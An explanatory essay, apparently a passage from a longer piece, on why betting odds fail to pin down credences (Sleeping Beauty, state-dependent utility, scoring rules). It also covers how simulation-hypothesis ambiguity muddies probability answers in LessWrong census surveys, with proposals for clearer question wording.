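| One money bet for the whole experiment | 0.5 |

The coin and Beauty's evidence are the same in every row. When someone asks for a probability in a case like this, Matolcsi asks which bet they have in mind. He thinks the puzzle matters because the value of copied experiences also affects any attempt to use bets on experiences to define the probability of being in a simulation.

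One could reply that Beauty has a definite credence and is only adjusting her bets to the rules. Adlam points out that the puzzle mixes uncertainty about the world, here the coin, with uncertainty about which of two wakings in the same world is happening. She doesn't analyze mixed cases, but says in a footnote that her thesis seems to support the "double halfer" position. On this view, Beauty gives heads 1/2 when she wakes, and still gives it 1/2 if told this is her first waking. Someone who starts at 1/2 and splits the tails half equally between the two wakings would move to 2/3 on hearing this, while someone who starts at 1/3 would move to 1/2. The double halfer should still demand 2-to-1 odds for a money bet on heads at every waking, because she loses twice if the coin lands tails, so her betting rate is 1/3 even though her credence is 1/2.

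### A happy planet far away

The best prize Matolcsi finds for measuring credences with bets is a happy planet that appears too far away for anything on Earth to affect it. Hyperinflation wouldn't make the planet less valuable, so someone has a 10% credence in hyperinflation if they are indifferent between getting the planet if hyperinflation happens and getting it if a random number between 0 and 1 falls below 0.10. In Sleeping Beauty, he thinks this prize brings him back to a credence of 1/3 in heads, presumably because two happy planets are twice as good as one.

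This definition is useful for ordinary decisions. When Matolcsi decides whether to carry an umbrella, he compares the work he would lose by getting drenched with the work he would lose by carrying and storing the umbrella. Since he tries to work on things that matter to him, he can compare this lost work with the value of distant planets. He can then use the same probability of rain in decisions about a jacket or an investment in farmland.

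When the question is whether he is in a simulation, however, the implied probability depends on where the planet appears. Suppose there is one original person and 1,000 simulated copies who all make the same choice. Each chooses between a planet if they are simulated and a planet with probability $p$. The implied probability of being simulated is the $p$ that makes the two options equally good. If all the planets appear outside the simulations, the first option produces 1,000 planets and the second produces $1{,}001p$ on average, so the implied probability is about 99.9%. If each planet appears in the same world as the person choosing, and planets in simulations last only a thousandth as long, 1,000 simulated planets are worth one outside, so the implied probability is 50%.

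Bets about the number of alien civilizations also depend on what the bettor values. An extra happy planet might add less value to a universe already full of them than to an empty one. Someone who thinks so will bet as if a crowded universe were less likely than they believe it is. Matolcsi concludes that betting doesn't provide a clean definition of probability that is useful for every question.

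### The product of probability and utility

Decision theorists call this general problem state-dependent utility, meaning that an outcome's value depends on the state of the world in which it occurs. In 1954 Leonard Savage showed that if a person's preferences meet certain conditions, exactly one probability distribution is consistent with that person maximizing expected utility. But the distribution is unique only if we assume that each outcome has the same value in every state.

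Without that assumption, let $P(s)$ be the probability of state $s$ and $u(c,s)$ the utility of outcome $c$ in that state. If an action $f$ leads to outcome $f(s)$ in state $s$, its expected utility is

$$\sum_s P(s)\,u(f(s),s)$$

Now choose any positive number $k_s$ for each state. Multiply that state's probability by $k_s$, divide its utilities by $k_s$, and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1:

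$$P'(s)=\frac{k_sP(s)}{Z},\qquad u'(c,s)=\frac{u(c,s)}{k_s},\qquad Z=\sum_t k_tP(t)$$

In the new expected utility, each $k_s$ cancels, leaving

$$\sum_s P'(s)\,u'(f(s),s)=\frac1Z\sum_s P(s)\,u(f(s),s)$$

Every action's expected utility has changed by the same factor, $1/Z$, so the person ranks all actions as before. By choosing suitable $k_s$, we can turn $P$ into any other distribution that gives positive probability to the same states. We can't determine which distribution is the person's by observing more bets, because both descriptions imply the same choice for every possible bet.

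Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane illustrated the problem in 1990 with two currencies. In a simple version, suppose a dollar will buy either 100 yen or 200 yen next year, and a trader is indifferent between receiving a dollar only in the first case and receiving one only in the second. If a dollar is worth the same to the trader in both cases, they think the cases are equally likely. The trader is therefore also indifferent between 100 yen in the first case and 200 yen in the second. If a yen is worth the same to them in both cases, they must think the first case is twice as likely, with a probability of 2/3. All of the trader's choices are consistent with either combination of probabilities and values.

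These choices depend on how much the actions differ in utility within each state. If every action leads to an equally good outcome in a state, we can't infer from the person's choices how probable they think that state is. Being the copy of Matolcsi that is about to end is such a state if he can bet only money. He would accept the same bets whether he thought it almost certain or very unlikely that he was that copy.

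A commenter on *Probabilities are not the right concept* suggested imagining bets that pay a fixed amount of utility instead of chocolate. This makes $v_1$ equal to $v_0$ by definition, so the bet gives the right probability for someone who already knows their own utilities. But an outsider setting up the bet would need to know how much the person values a planet in a simulation relative to one outside, and the person's choices don't determine that.

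### Ramsey's neutral propositions

In his 1926 essay *Truth and Probability*, Frank Ramsey proposed a way to measure utilities and credences together. The prizes in his bets are complete descriptions of how the world turns out, so they include everything the person cares about. The method starts with an "ethically neutral" proposition, whose truth or falsity doesn't matter to the person in itself.

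Let $N$ be such a proposition, and suppose the person prefers outcome $\alpha$ to outcome $\beta$. If they are indifferent between "$\alpha$ if $N$, otherwise $\beta$" and "$\beta$ if $N$, otherwise $\alpha$", their credence in $N$ must be 1/2. They can then use $N$ as a fair coin to compare differences in utility. If they are indifferent between "$\alpha$ if $N$, otherwise $\delta$" and "$\beta$ if $N$, otherwise $\gamma$", then

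$$\tfrac12u(\alpha)+\tfrac12u(\delta)=\tfrac12u(\beta)+\tfrac12u(\gamma)$$

and so $u(\alpha)-u(\beta)=u(\gamma)-u(\delta)$. Enough comparisons of this kind produce a scale of utility. To measure the person's credence in any other claim $A$, we look for an outcome $\alpha$ that is exactly as good to them as the gamble "$\beta$ if $A$, otherwise $\gamma$". Their credence is then

$$P(A)=\frac{u(\alpha)-u(\gamma)}{u(\beta)-u(\gamma)}$$

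Here $\beta$ describes a world where $A$ is true and $\gamma$ a world where $A$ is false, so any difference in what a prize is worth in the two worlds is already included.

To apply this to simulations, we need a proposition that is neutral whether or not the person is simulated. A good candidate is whether some digit of π that nobody has calculated is even. The answer is the same in every world, simulators can't change it, and few people care what it is. A coin toss might not be neutral, since simulators could start an extra copy of the person whenever a coin lands heads, much as the researchers wake Beauty an extra time for tails. Simulators could also make copies depending on the digit, but someone who thinks they don't can treat it as a fair coin.

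The harder part is comparing utilities in different kinds of world. For this, Ramsey's method requires gambles such as "a happy planet in a simulated world if the digit is even, and a happy planet in an unsimulated world if it is odd". Nobody can offer this gamble, because the digit doesn't determine which kind of world the person lives in. The person can only say what they would prefer if it did. A gamble in which a digit of π decides whether a war ends is also impossible to offer, but people have some experience of what money and chocolate are worth in war and peace.

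### Repairs that use hypothetical preferences

*On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) proposes axioms that use both a person's actual preferences and the preferences they would have under a hypothetical probability distribution. For example, if someone assumed that their chance of being simulated was 1/2, they might be indifferent between getting 1,000 planets if they are simulated and getting one planet if they aren't. A planet in a simulation would then be worth a thousandth as much to them as a planet outside. If, with their real beliefs, they are indifferent between getting one planet if they are simulated and getting one planet if they aren't, they must think they are 1,000 times as likely to be simulated as not to be.

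*On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) shows that the 1983 system can't guarantee a unique probability, because it depends on an arbitrary auxiliary probability. The paper develops another system, first designed by Karni and Schmeidler, that does guarantee uniqueness.

*An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) gives a more general version. A person has one set of preferences over ordinary actions and another over lotteries that deliver a state together with a prize. Such a lottery might offer equal chances of a simulated life with a planet and an unsimulated life without one. Both sets of preferences must meet the standard von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions for maximizing expected utility, and they must agree about prizes within any single state. Together they determine a unique probability distribution conditional on a suitable set of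 states. Those states must exclude any in which all prizes are equally good, because neither set of preferences can determine that state's probability.

A raw probability can therefore be well defined for someone whose preferences include these comparisons. But the extra preferences concern choices that nobody will ever make, so an observer has to rely on the person's own report of them. If someone has no idea how many simulated planets are worth one outside the simulation, their raw probability is not well defined.

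### Scores for accurate forecasts

Forecasters often receive scores for their accuracy instead of choosing bets. Under the squared-error rule, a forecaster who reports $r$ gets a penalty of $(1-r)^2$ if the event happens and $r^2$ if it doesn't. The forecaster's expected penalty is lowest when $r$ equals their credence. Statisticians call a score with this property proper.

*Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, by Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler (reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld 1999), compares how well scoring rules, lotteries and promissory notes, which pay if the event occurs, elicit probabilities from experts who also stand to gain or lose from the event. If an expert's utility rises in proportion to money, all three methods recover the expert's probability. If extra dollars become less valuable as the expert gets richer, lotteries still work when the expert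 has no other stake in the event, but scoring rules and promissory notes work only in the limit as the payments approach zero. If such an expert also has another stake in the event, all three methods can give the wrong probability.

For example, a farmer who has a credence of 20% in a drought expects to have $100,000 if it rains and $25,000 if it doesn't. Suppose the value of an extra dollar to the farmer is inversely proportional to what they have, so it is four times as high in a drought. The fair price of a note that pays a dollar in a drought is then

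$$\frac{0.2\times4}{0.2\times4+0.8\times1}=0.50$$

The farmer would pay up to 50 cents, because the note works as insurance. Kadane and colleagues found especially large distortions in a market at equilibrium. Traders in such a market have bought and sold until they are indifferent to one more small trade at the market price, so the bets they would accept reveal that price even if they disagree about how likely the event is.

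These distortions come from the forecaster's finances. But a forecaster who cares only about accuracy can face a similar problem if accuracy matters more in some worlds than in others. Suppose world $i$ has a raw probability $p_i$, an event has a probability $q_i$ in that world, and a unit of squared error there costs the forecaster $v_i$. The expected cost of reporting $r$ is

$$L(r)=\sum_i p_iv_i\big[q_i(1-r)^2+(1-q_i)r^2\big]=\sum_i p_iv_i\big[(r-q_i)^2+q_i(1-q_i)\big]$$

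The last term doesn't depend on $r$, so we only need to minimize the squared distance from each $q_i$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$2\sum_i p_iv_i(r-q_i)=0\qquad\text{so}\qquad r^*=\frac{\sum_i p_iv_iq_i}{\sum_i p_iv_i}$$

The best report is an average of the forecasts in the different worlds, with weights that depend on each world's raw probability and on how much accuracy matters there. This average has the same form as the stakes-weighted probability, with the stakes set by the score.

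Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 90% in being simulated, and expects rain with a probability of 80% in the simulation and 20% in base reality. The raw probability of rain is $0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.2=0.74$. If accuracy matters 100 times as much in base reality, the best report is

$$\frac{0.9\times0.8+0.1\times100\times0.2}{0.9+0.1\times100}\approx0.25$$

Someone who sees only the report of 0.25 can't tell whether the forecaster thinks rain is unlikely or cares little about accuracy in a simulation. Using another proper score, such as the logarithmic one, doesn't help, because the weights $p_iv_i$, rescaled to add up to 1, act like an ordinary probability distribution, and a proper score rewards an honest report of that distribution.

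If accuracy matters equally in every world, all the $v_i$ are the same and the best report is the raw probability. This is a reasonable rule for someone who only wants to know the truth, but it leaves open how to count copies. Sleeping Beauty should report 1/3 if she wants to minimize her total squared error over all her wakings, since any error after tails counts twice, but 1/2 if she wants to minimize the average per waking within each experiment.

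### Credence as a state of mind

Many philosophers would accept all of this and still say that credences are real. To them, a credence is a state of mind that affects how a person bets but doesn't consist in betting, just as a fever isn't defined by the reading on a thermometer. Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek argued in 2007 for treating degree of belief as a basic concept. One of their examples is a Zen monk who has credences but no preferences. The monk would have no reason to choose either side of any bet, yet could still think rain more likely than snow. Matolcsi notes that Joe Carlsmith is also sceptical of defining everything through betting.

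The mathematics of state-dependent utility is compatible with this view. *Realism and representations in decision theory* argues that two descriptions can determine the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent. For example, two people could make all the same choices even though one gives 99.9% credence to being simulated and cares very little about what happens in a simulation, while the other gives it 50% and cares much more.

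Bets can also change the belief they are supposed to measure. *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief* covers cases where someone's credence in a claim differs from their credence that it would be true if they had the chance to bet on it and did. For example, I may be nearly certain that nobody will offer me a bet today, but I would lose any bet on that claim because the offer makes it false. Bets about simulations may have the same problem. Matolcsi thinks simulators are especially curious about people who think about the simulation hypothesis, so an offer to bet on it could be evidence of being in a simulation.

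He answers the mental-state view by arguing that the other signs of belief are bets too. Anticipating an event means spending time on its consequences, and that time is wasted if the event doesn't happen. People are surprised when they have spent their time planning for something else. This seems to explain why anticipation is useful, but it doesn't show that anticipation is only a bet. It also doesn't recover a unique probability, because an hour of planning can be worth more in one world than in another.

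Another approach starts with comparisons of confidence, which involve no prizes. Konek examines ways to explain credence through opinions of the form "$X$ is at least as likely as $Y$". If someone thinks rain is more likely than three heads in a row but less likely than two, their credence is between 1/8 and 1/4, and comparisons with longer runs of tosses can narrow the range. This avoids the problem of state-dependent utility, as long as the comparisons express confidence rather than preferences between bets. It doesn't settle whether Sleeping Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 or 1/3.

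### Imprecise credences

Matolcsi assumes that there must always be one set of odds at which he is indifferent. For many questions, people don't seem to have one. Someone might pay up to 10 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if a war ends this year, and sell it for 30 cents or more, but have no view about the prices in between. If a dollar is worth the same to them in both cases, we could describe them as having an imprecise credence, a range from 10% to 30%.

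Such a person violates completeness, the condition that for any two options someone either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (1995), in *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences*, show that a set of expected utilities can still represent preferences that violate completeness. Under further conditions, the set consists of pairs, each with a probability distribution and a utility that is almost independent of the state. *Shape of Incomplete Preferences* drops both completeness and state-independence, and arrives at a set of probabilities paired with state-dependent utilities. A person can therefore make orderly choices without basing them on a single probability.

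Imprecision can also describe an observer's knowledge of someone whose betting rate is exact. If the value of the prize could vary between states without limit, almost any credence would fit the bets. But if we know roughly how much that value could vary, we can calculate the range of credences that fit. In the notation used for the money bets, the odds implied by a bet are the person's true odds multiplied by $v_1/v_0$. For a betting rate of 10%, the results are as follows.

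| Value of the prize if the event happens, relative to its value if it doesn't | Credences that fit a betting rate of 10% |
|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.1 times | 9.2% to 11% |
| 0.5 to 2 times | 5.3% to 18% |
| 0.001 to 1,000 times | 0.01% to 99% |

A small bet on rain probably belongs in the first row, where the range is narrow enough for most purposes. But a bet on being in a simulation could easily belong in the last row, where we can infer almost nothing about the person's credence from a betting rate of exactly 10%.

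## What a credence reported in a survey measures

Surveys ask people for a number without having them bet on it. The December 2024 census on LessWrong, the forum where much of the argument about malign priors took place, included a set of probability questions. One respondent found some of them awkward because of "the recent argument that (raw) probabilities are cursed", which is Matolcsi's slogan from that year. The respondent wrote that a god is more likely to exist if we are in a simulation, and the census asked about simulations separately. So the respondent weighted the answers by leverage, meaning how much a person can affect in each situation, and admitted doing it "in an unprincipled way".

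The same person wanted the option to answer "undefined". The questions about reviving frozen people and living to 1,000 had mostly led to a "divide-by-zero exception". Stakes-weighting divides by the total amount at stake, so the result is undefined if someone thinks nothing is at stake. This may explain the exception.

The census's organiser, who writes as Screwtape, replied that he was confident somebody had used a less principled method. He wanted people to give a number, however rough, and thought that mentioning "not applicable" as an option would get him fewer numbers. That is sensible for a volunteer survey, but the median then combines estimates of different quantities, because some people weight by leverage and others don't.

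### The figures from the 2024 census

The census drew 279 responses, and LessWrong's *Surveys*, an index of posts, dates the results to March 14, 2025. Screwtape ran another census from December 2025, announced in *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025). The index lists no results for it, so the 2024 figures seem to be the latest.

| Question | First quartile | Median | Third quartile | Mean | Answers |
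|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| We are in a simulation | 2% | 15% | 40% | 25.8% | 219 |
| There is a god | 0% | 1% | 20% | 14.2% | 236 |
| Supernatural events have occurred | 0% | 0.1% | 5% | 11.6% | 238 |
| Catastrophe before 2100 | 10% | 30% | 65.25% | 38.7% | 236 |

The third question covered supernatural events since the beginning of the universe, "including God, ghosts, magic, etc." The fourth was about the probability that the human race "will NOT make it to 2100" without a catastrophe that kills more than 90% of people. This wording has two negations, and a respondent asked for a version with none.

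The negations may have affected the answers a lot. In the 2023 census, the medians for simulation, God and the supernatural were 10%, 1% and 0.5%, all fairly close to the 2024 figures, but the median for catastrophe was 65%, compared with 30% in 2024. LessWrong's readers probably didn't become that much more hopeful in a year. The capital letters in "NOT" suggest that Screwtape added the word for 2024, and he labelled that year's answers "fixed". If the 2023 question asked about getting to 2100 safely, its median implies a 35% chance of catastrophe, close to the 2024 figure.

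The census included a question about whether the Earth is flat, as a check for joke answers, and 246 people gave a probability for it. At least 27 of them didn't answer the question about being in a simulation. They may have had no opinion or objected to the question.

### Three readings of one question

Suppose a respondent thinks there is a 60% chance that we are in a simulation. They think a catastrophe has a 20% chance of happening if we aren't in a simulation and 2% if we are, perhaps because they expect simulators to protect a simulation they find interesting. They could honestly give three different answers to a question about the catastrophe's probability.

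The raw probability counts every situation the respondent might be in:

$$0.4\times0.20+0.6\times0.02=0.092$$

A conditional report is a credence stated under a fixed assumption. If the assumption is that we aren't in a simulation, the answer is 20% whatever the respondent thinks about simulations.

If the decision matters 1,000 times as much outside a simulation, the stakes-weighted answer is

$$\frac{0.4\times1{,}000\times0.20+0.6\times1\times0.02}{0.4\times1{,}000+0.6\times1}\approx0.1997$$

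This is almost the same as the conditional report because simulations have only 0.15% of the weight after the adjustment. With stakes of 10 to 1, the answer would be about 17.7%, and with equal stakes, it would be the raw 9.2%.

The difference between the raw and conditional answers has a simple form. Let $w$ be the credence in being simulated, $q_1$ the event's probability if we are, and $q_0$ its probability if we aren't. Then

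$$\text{raw}-\text{conditional}=(1-w)q_0+wq_1-q_0=w(q_1-q_0)$$

Since $q_1$ and $q_0$ are both between 0 and 1, the two answers can't differ by more than $w$. At least half of the respondents to the census question on simulation gave 15% or less, so for them the readings differ by at most 15 percentage points on any question. If respondents agreed with the 20% and 2% above, the difference on catastrophe would be at most 2.7 points for this group and at least 7.2 points for the quarter who gave 40% or more.

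These differences depend on what counts as a catastrophe. If simulators switch a simulation off, everyone in it is gone. A respondent who counts this as a catastrophe, and who gives it an 80% chance of happening before 2100 given that they are simulated, should replace the 2% with at least 80%. If they put 60% on being simulated, their raw answer rises from 9.2% to at least 56%. The conditional report stays at 20%, and the stakes-weighted figure rises only to about 20.1%.

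### What a median over mixed readings hides

Suppose 100 people all have the beliefs in the first example. If 45 of them report the raw probability, 9.2%, and 55 report the conditional one, 20%, the median is 20%. If ten of the second group had read the question the other way, the median would be 9.2%. In both cases the first quartile is 9.2% and the third is 20%, so anyone reading the results would think these people disagreed about the risk of catastrophe.

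Mixed readings can also hide real disagreement. Someone who gives no credence to simulations and thinks catastrophe has a 9.2% chance would write down the same number as a person from the first example who reports the raw probability. But they would disagree about how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe, because the person from the first example thinks the risk is 20% in the situations where spending does the most good.

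The respondent who weighted by leverage can't have distorted the 2024 results much, because one answer out of 236 can change the mean by at most about 0.4 percentage points. It's harder to say how many others chose a reading without mentioning it. At least one other respondent noticed the problem, commenting that it wasn't clear how the simulation question interacts with others, such as the one about God.

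### A check for consistency

The answers about simulations and the supernatural put a limit on each other. If a simulator who reaches into the simulation counts as a supernatural event, then

$$P(\text{supernatural})\ \ge\ P(\text{simulation})\times P(\text{simulators have intervened}\mid\text{simulation})$$

Someone who gave the median answer to both questions, 15% and 0.1%, can assign a probability of at most $0.001/0.15$, or 1 in 150, to simulators having intervened, given that there are any. That is a strong opinion about how simulators behave, and it is hard to reconcile with Matolcsi's guess that many simulations are short and cover only one person's decision. Starting such a simulation halfway through a life, with the memories already in place, looks like an intervention.

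The median answers may come from different people, so the check has to use each person's own pair of answers. Summary figures can give very different impressions. If the same people had answered both questions and all agreed about the chance of intervention, the means would be consistent with a chance as high as $11.6/25.8$, or about 45%.

An answer can fail the check without being a mistake, because the respondent may not count simulators as supernatural. Earlier censuses defined supernatural events as those involving "ontologically basic mental entities", meaning minds that can't be broken down into non-mental parts. In discussions of those censuses, some readers argued that simulators wouldn't qualify because they would presumably have brains or circuits. Others thought that whatever lies outside the simulation is supernatural by definition, and that beings who created our universe are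 gods. One reader had considered the supernatural a contradiction in terms and entered 0, the same probability they would give to 2+2=5.

Respondents can also fail the check by interpreting one question differently from the next. Someone might give 15% to simulation, then 0.1% to the supernatural on the assumption that we aren't in a simulation. The 0.1% is then a conditional credence, so the inequality doesn't apply to it.

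The answers about God pose a similar puzzle. A supernatural creator would seem to count as a supernatural event, so the probability of the supernatural should be at least as high as the probability of God. But the median answer was 0.1% for the supernatural and 1% for God. A respondent in 2024 pointed out that these answers could be consistent if God created the universe and then left it alone, as many people have believed. If the creation itself doesn't count as an event in the universe, such a god could exist without any supernatural event having occurred. The respondent suggested asking about "acts of God" or stating whether a god who never intervenes counts. The same clarification would help with simulators, who might also start a universe and leave it alone.

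### Which questions depend on the reading

The readings agree when an event is equally likely in a simulation and outside one. The next table uses a 60% credence in being simulated and stakes of 1,000 to 1. The other numbers are invented.

| Event | Chance if not simulated | Chance if simulated | Raw | Conditional | Stakes-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain tomorrow | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
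| AI that can do most jobs by 2040 | 70% | 60% | 64% | 70% | 70% |
| Catastrophe before 2100 | 20% | 2% | 9.2% | 20% | 20% |
| Someone created our universe, counting simulators | 1% | 100% | 60.4% | 1% | 1.1% |
| We are in a simulation | 0% | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0.15% |

A realistic simulation has to include weather, so the forecast for rain tomorrow is about the same in simulated and unsimulated worlds, as long as the simulation lasts until then. AI timelines differ a little more because some simulations may end before the technology arrives. In the last row, the conditional report is useless because the answer already follows from the assumption.

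In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, Matolcsi deals with this by answering questions about rain, hyperinflation or AI timelines as if we live in a material world and aren't in a simulation. He doesn't mention the assumption each time. In the comments, he defends this by saying it lets him talk about the probability of an AI takeover without misleading anyone, provided the listener also thinks people should mostly act as if the assumption is true.

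Matolcsi was replying to a commenter who had gone further and stopped answering when people asked for P(doom), the usual shorthand for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, because the question ends up involving simulations, anthropics and the existence of God. Matolcsi's convention seems better than not answering. A person who works on AI safety usually has an opinion, separate from those issues, about how likely a takeover is in an ordinary material world, and the questioner probably wants that opinion.

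But Matolcsi won't apply his convention to religion. If someone asks him for the probability that Jesus rose from the dead, adding "assuming a materialistic universe" defeats the purpose of the question. Leaving out simulations also seems unfair to him, because gods and simulators are so similar. Someone reading about Jesus might wonder whether Jesus is an important character in a larger simulation and whether the simulators are testing how people think about him. So instead of giving a probability, Matolcsi answers that "for complicated philosophical reasons, I'm mostly acting as if he was an ordinary human".

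His other reason for refusing is about how to count observers. By his account, a prominent strain of Mormon theology holds that people become gods and create new worlds, in a chain with no beginning or end. Anyone who accepts the self-indication assumption would have reason to favor this endless chain over a single world, because it has more inhabitants. Matolcsi says he would love to read a sincere version of this argument but couldn't find one. The probability a survey respondent gives for a religion being true therefore also depends on their view of anthropics, which few respondents will have thought about.

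The convention causes problems even for ordinary questions. In the 2024 census, 11 of the 275 people who described their religious views, about 4%, were committed theists. To assume a material world, they have to set aside a belief that perhaps affects how they expect history to end. Their conditional reports are still meaningful, but they aren't their all-things-considered beliefs about the future. And if only some respondents follow the convention, without saying so, the median again mixes conditional and unconditional credences.

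### Larger effects from ordinary ambiguity

Surveys have plenty of ambiguity even without simulations. For *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (2021), Rob Bensinger surveyed about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, of whom 44 replied. He asked how likely the future was to be drastically less valuable than it could have been, first because humanity did too little technical safety research, and then because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%.

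Several respondents explained how their number depended on how they read the question. One gave 50% for the second question, but more like 15% on the most plausible narrow reading. Another gave 56%, or 38% if Bensinger meant the words literally. A third gave 96%, but would have said 85% if people who deploy an AI without caring what happens don't count as having intended something else. For the first question, one person gave 15%, assuming that researchers would hand over instructions to whoever built the AI, and would have said about 30% if the researchers built it themselves.

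| Source of the difference | Change in the answer |
|---|---|
| Broad or narrow reading of "not doing what people intended" | 35 points |
| Literal or intended meaning of the same phrase | 18 points |
| Research before or during the building of AI | 15 points |
| Whether careless deployment counts | 11 points |
| Raw or conditional, with 60% on simulation | 10.8 points |
| Raw or conditional, with 15% on simulation | 2.7 points |

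The first four rows come from people who chose to comment, so they probably overstate the typical effect. The last two rows rely on the invented 20% and 2%. Still, the reading Matolcsi worries about seems to matter less than the meaning of an ordinary phrase for someone near the census median on simulations, and it matters about as much for someone who is fairly sure they are simulated.

A small difference in percentage points can be large in proportion. A forum question, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a median probability of about 5% to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. Suppose a researcher gives these outcomes a 5% probability if we are not in a simulation and 0.5% if we are. If they think there is a 60% chance that we are in a simulation, their raw probability is 2.3%, less than half of 5%.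 If they think the chance is 15%, their raw probability is 4.3%, which most surveys wouldn't be precise enough to distinguish from 5%.

The format of the answer can also change what a number means. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters, asked forecasters to predict what share of a panel would later choose each of three AI progress scenarios as the best match for what had happened. The institute reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that a candidate's predicted share of the vote is not the same as their chance of winning the election. For instance, someone who was certain that 60% of the panel would choose slow progress would answer 60%, even though they were sure that slow progress would win. The institute then changed the wording of its report.

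The 2024 census also included an experiment on wording. Screwtape split respondents into two groups by birth date. One group gave separate probabilities for two US policy outcomes, with means of 36.4% for new tariffs and 23.1% for spending cuts. The other gave a single probability for both happening, with a mean of 25.9%. Two events can't be more likely to both happen than either is alone, so the second group's mean is a little too high. But only about 100 people gave each answer, so chance could easily produce a gap of 2.8 points.

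Respondents also make simpler errors. When 261 people were asked for the percentage chance that a fair coin lands heads, 4 wrote 0.5 instead of 50. Someone who makes this error throughout a survey reports every probability as a hundredth of what they believe.

A survey could ask for stakes-weighted probabilities, but the answers would then also depend on people's stated values, which seem to be less consistent than their probabilities. In the 2024 census, Screwtape hid four questions, three of which together implied an answer to the fourth. The median respondent would pay $20,000 for five extra points of IQ, or $4,000 a point, and would give up 0.65 points to use AI chatbots for a year. That makes chatbots worth about $217 a month. The median respondent also valued a month of LessWrong at 0.9 months of chatbots, or about $195. But when asked directly what a monthly subscription to LessWrong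 would be worth, the median respondent said $5, about a fortieth of that.

Commenters offered some good explanations for the mismatch. For example, the first point of IQ may be worth more or less than the fifth, and the four medians can come from different people. But an error of that size in the stakes would change the answer little in the catastrophe example. If the true ratio were 25 to 1 instead of 1,000 to 1, the stakes-weighted answer would be 19.0% instead of 19.97%. The same error would matter much more to someone 99.9% sure of being simulated.

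### What calibration can establish

A person is well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Good calibration would be some evidence that a person's numbers mean something. The censuses have tested it for years, but not very thoroughly. In 2023 Screwtape asked for the weight of the Opportunity Mars rover, which is 185 kg. On average people gave themselves a 22% chance of being within 10% of the right answer, and about 12% of them were. In 2024 the question was the number of interconnected rail stations in Tokyo. The average confidence was 20%, and nobody was within 10% of the answer.

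These results look like overconfidence, but each census had only one such question, and a commenter on an earlier census pointed out that if the question is harder than it looks, the whole group will seem overconfident. Some respondents may also have read the rover question as asking for the total launch mass, which was 1,063 kg. In the 2025 census Screwtape accepted any year within 10% of the right one, so for 1776 any year from about 1600 to 1950 counted. After a commenter complained, he agreed that a fixed margin such as 50 years would have been better.

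A reader's analysis of a census with ten calibration questions found that the forum's most active users were overconfident by only about 0.14 questions out of ten, and removing one question about a video game reduced the gap to less than 0.01. *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* describes many hours spent on that year's calibration answers without getting them into a readable format, and another user had to analyse them.

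The 2023 census also asked about events that people could check by the end of the following year. The median respondent gave a 60% probability to the release of GPT-5, which OpenAI didn't release until August 2025, after the deadline. This one miss is weak evidence of poor calibration, because a well-calibrated person is wrong about 40% of the things they consider 60% likely.

Even with hundreds of questions, calibration wouldn't usually reveal which reading a person has in mind. All three readings give the same number for questions that resolve quickly and often, such as whether it will rain. They differ most on questions about simulations and gods, which may never resolve. If the simulators revealed themselves, people in simulations would learn the answer, but people in base reality would never get an equally clear sign that they weren't in one. A catastrophe that killed 90% of humanity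 would also leave few people to score their forecasts.

Results do help in an intermediate case. Suppose a forecaster faces a series of unrelated questions like the one about catastrophe, but about events that people survive. Each event has a 20% chance outside a simulation and a 2% chance inside one. If the forecaster gives the raw 9.2% every time, they will be badly calibrated either way, because about 20% of the events will happen if they are outside a simulation and about 2% if they are inside one.

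A better forecaster would learn from the results. Two of the first ten events happening is about 20 times as likely outside a simulation as inside one. After seeing that result, the forecaster should lower their credence in being simulated from 60% to about 7%, which raises their raw probability for the next event to 18.7%, close to the conditional 20%. A good record on such questions would therefore be evidence for someone's view of which kind of world we are in, to the extent that the two kinds differ in how often such events happen. It would be no evidence about simulators who imitate the ordinary world perfectly until an important decision, because the record would be the same with or without them.

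### Wording that removes the ambiguity

Most of this ambiguity is easy to remove by putting Matolcsi's assumption into the question. A survey could ask:

> Assume that we are not in a simulation and that nothing supernatural affects what happens. From 0 to 100%, how likely is it that a catastrophe will kill more than 90% of humanity before 2100?

This has no negation in the part that people have to estimate, and it settles whether switching off a simulation counts. It should also suit an organiser who wants numbers, since people who can't answer the raw question may be able to answer this one. People who object to the assumption could answer a second question:

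> If your answer would be different without that assumption, what would it be? Leave this blank if you don't have a number.

Changing an old question makes its answers harder to compare with earlier years. When a respondent asked for a clearer version of the question about living to 1,000, Screwtape said he would rather write a new question and ask both versions in the same year. That would work well here if the same people answered both versions, because Screwtape could look at how much each person's answer changed. If he instead divided people into two groups, as he did for the tariffs, a shift of 2.7 points would be too small to detect reliably. The answers about catastrophe had a standard deviation of 31 points, so with 118 people in each group, the difference between the two means would have a standard error of about 4 points.

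Adding an extra version of a question takes up survey space. Screwtape's plan in *2025 Unofficial LW Community Census, Request for Comments* (2025) allowed 15 probability questions, and someone with more survey experience had advised him that the upper limit is about 70 questions in total. He could include the extra version only for questions where the readings are likely to differ by several points, such as catastrophe, and omit it for questions about rain.

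A question about God needs different wording, because the assumption would rule God out. Researchers could ask, "How likely is it that an intelligent being created our universe, counting the makers of a simulation?" and then ask the same question excluding simulators. Someone in Matolcsi's position should be able to answer, "I don't have a number, but I act as if there is no such being."

People can make their answers clearer even when the question is vague. The respondent in the first example could expand "9%" to "20% if we aren't in a simulation and 2% if we are, and I give 60% to being in one." A reader can calculate the raw 9.2% from this, or apply their own view of the stakes.
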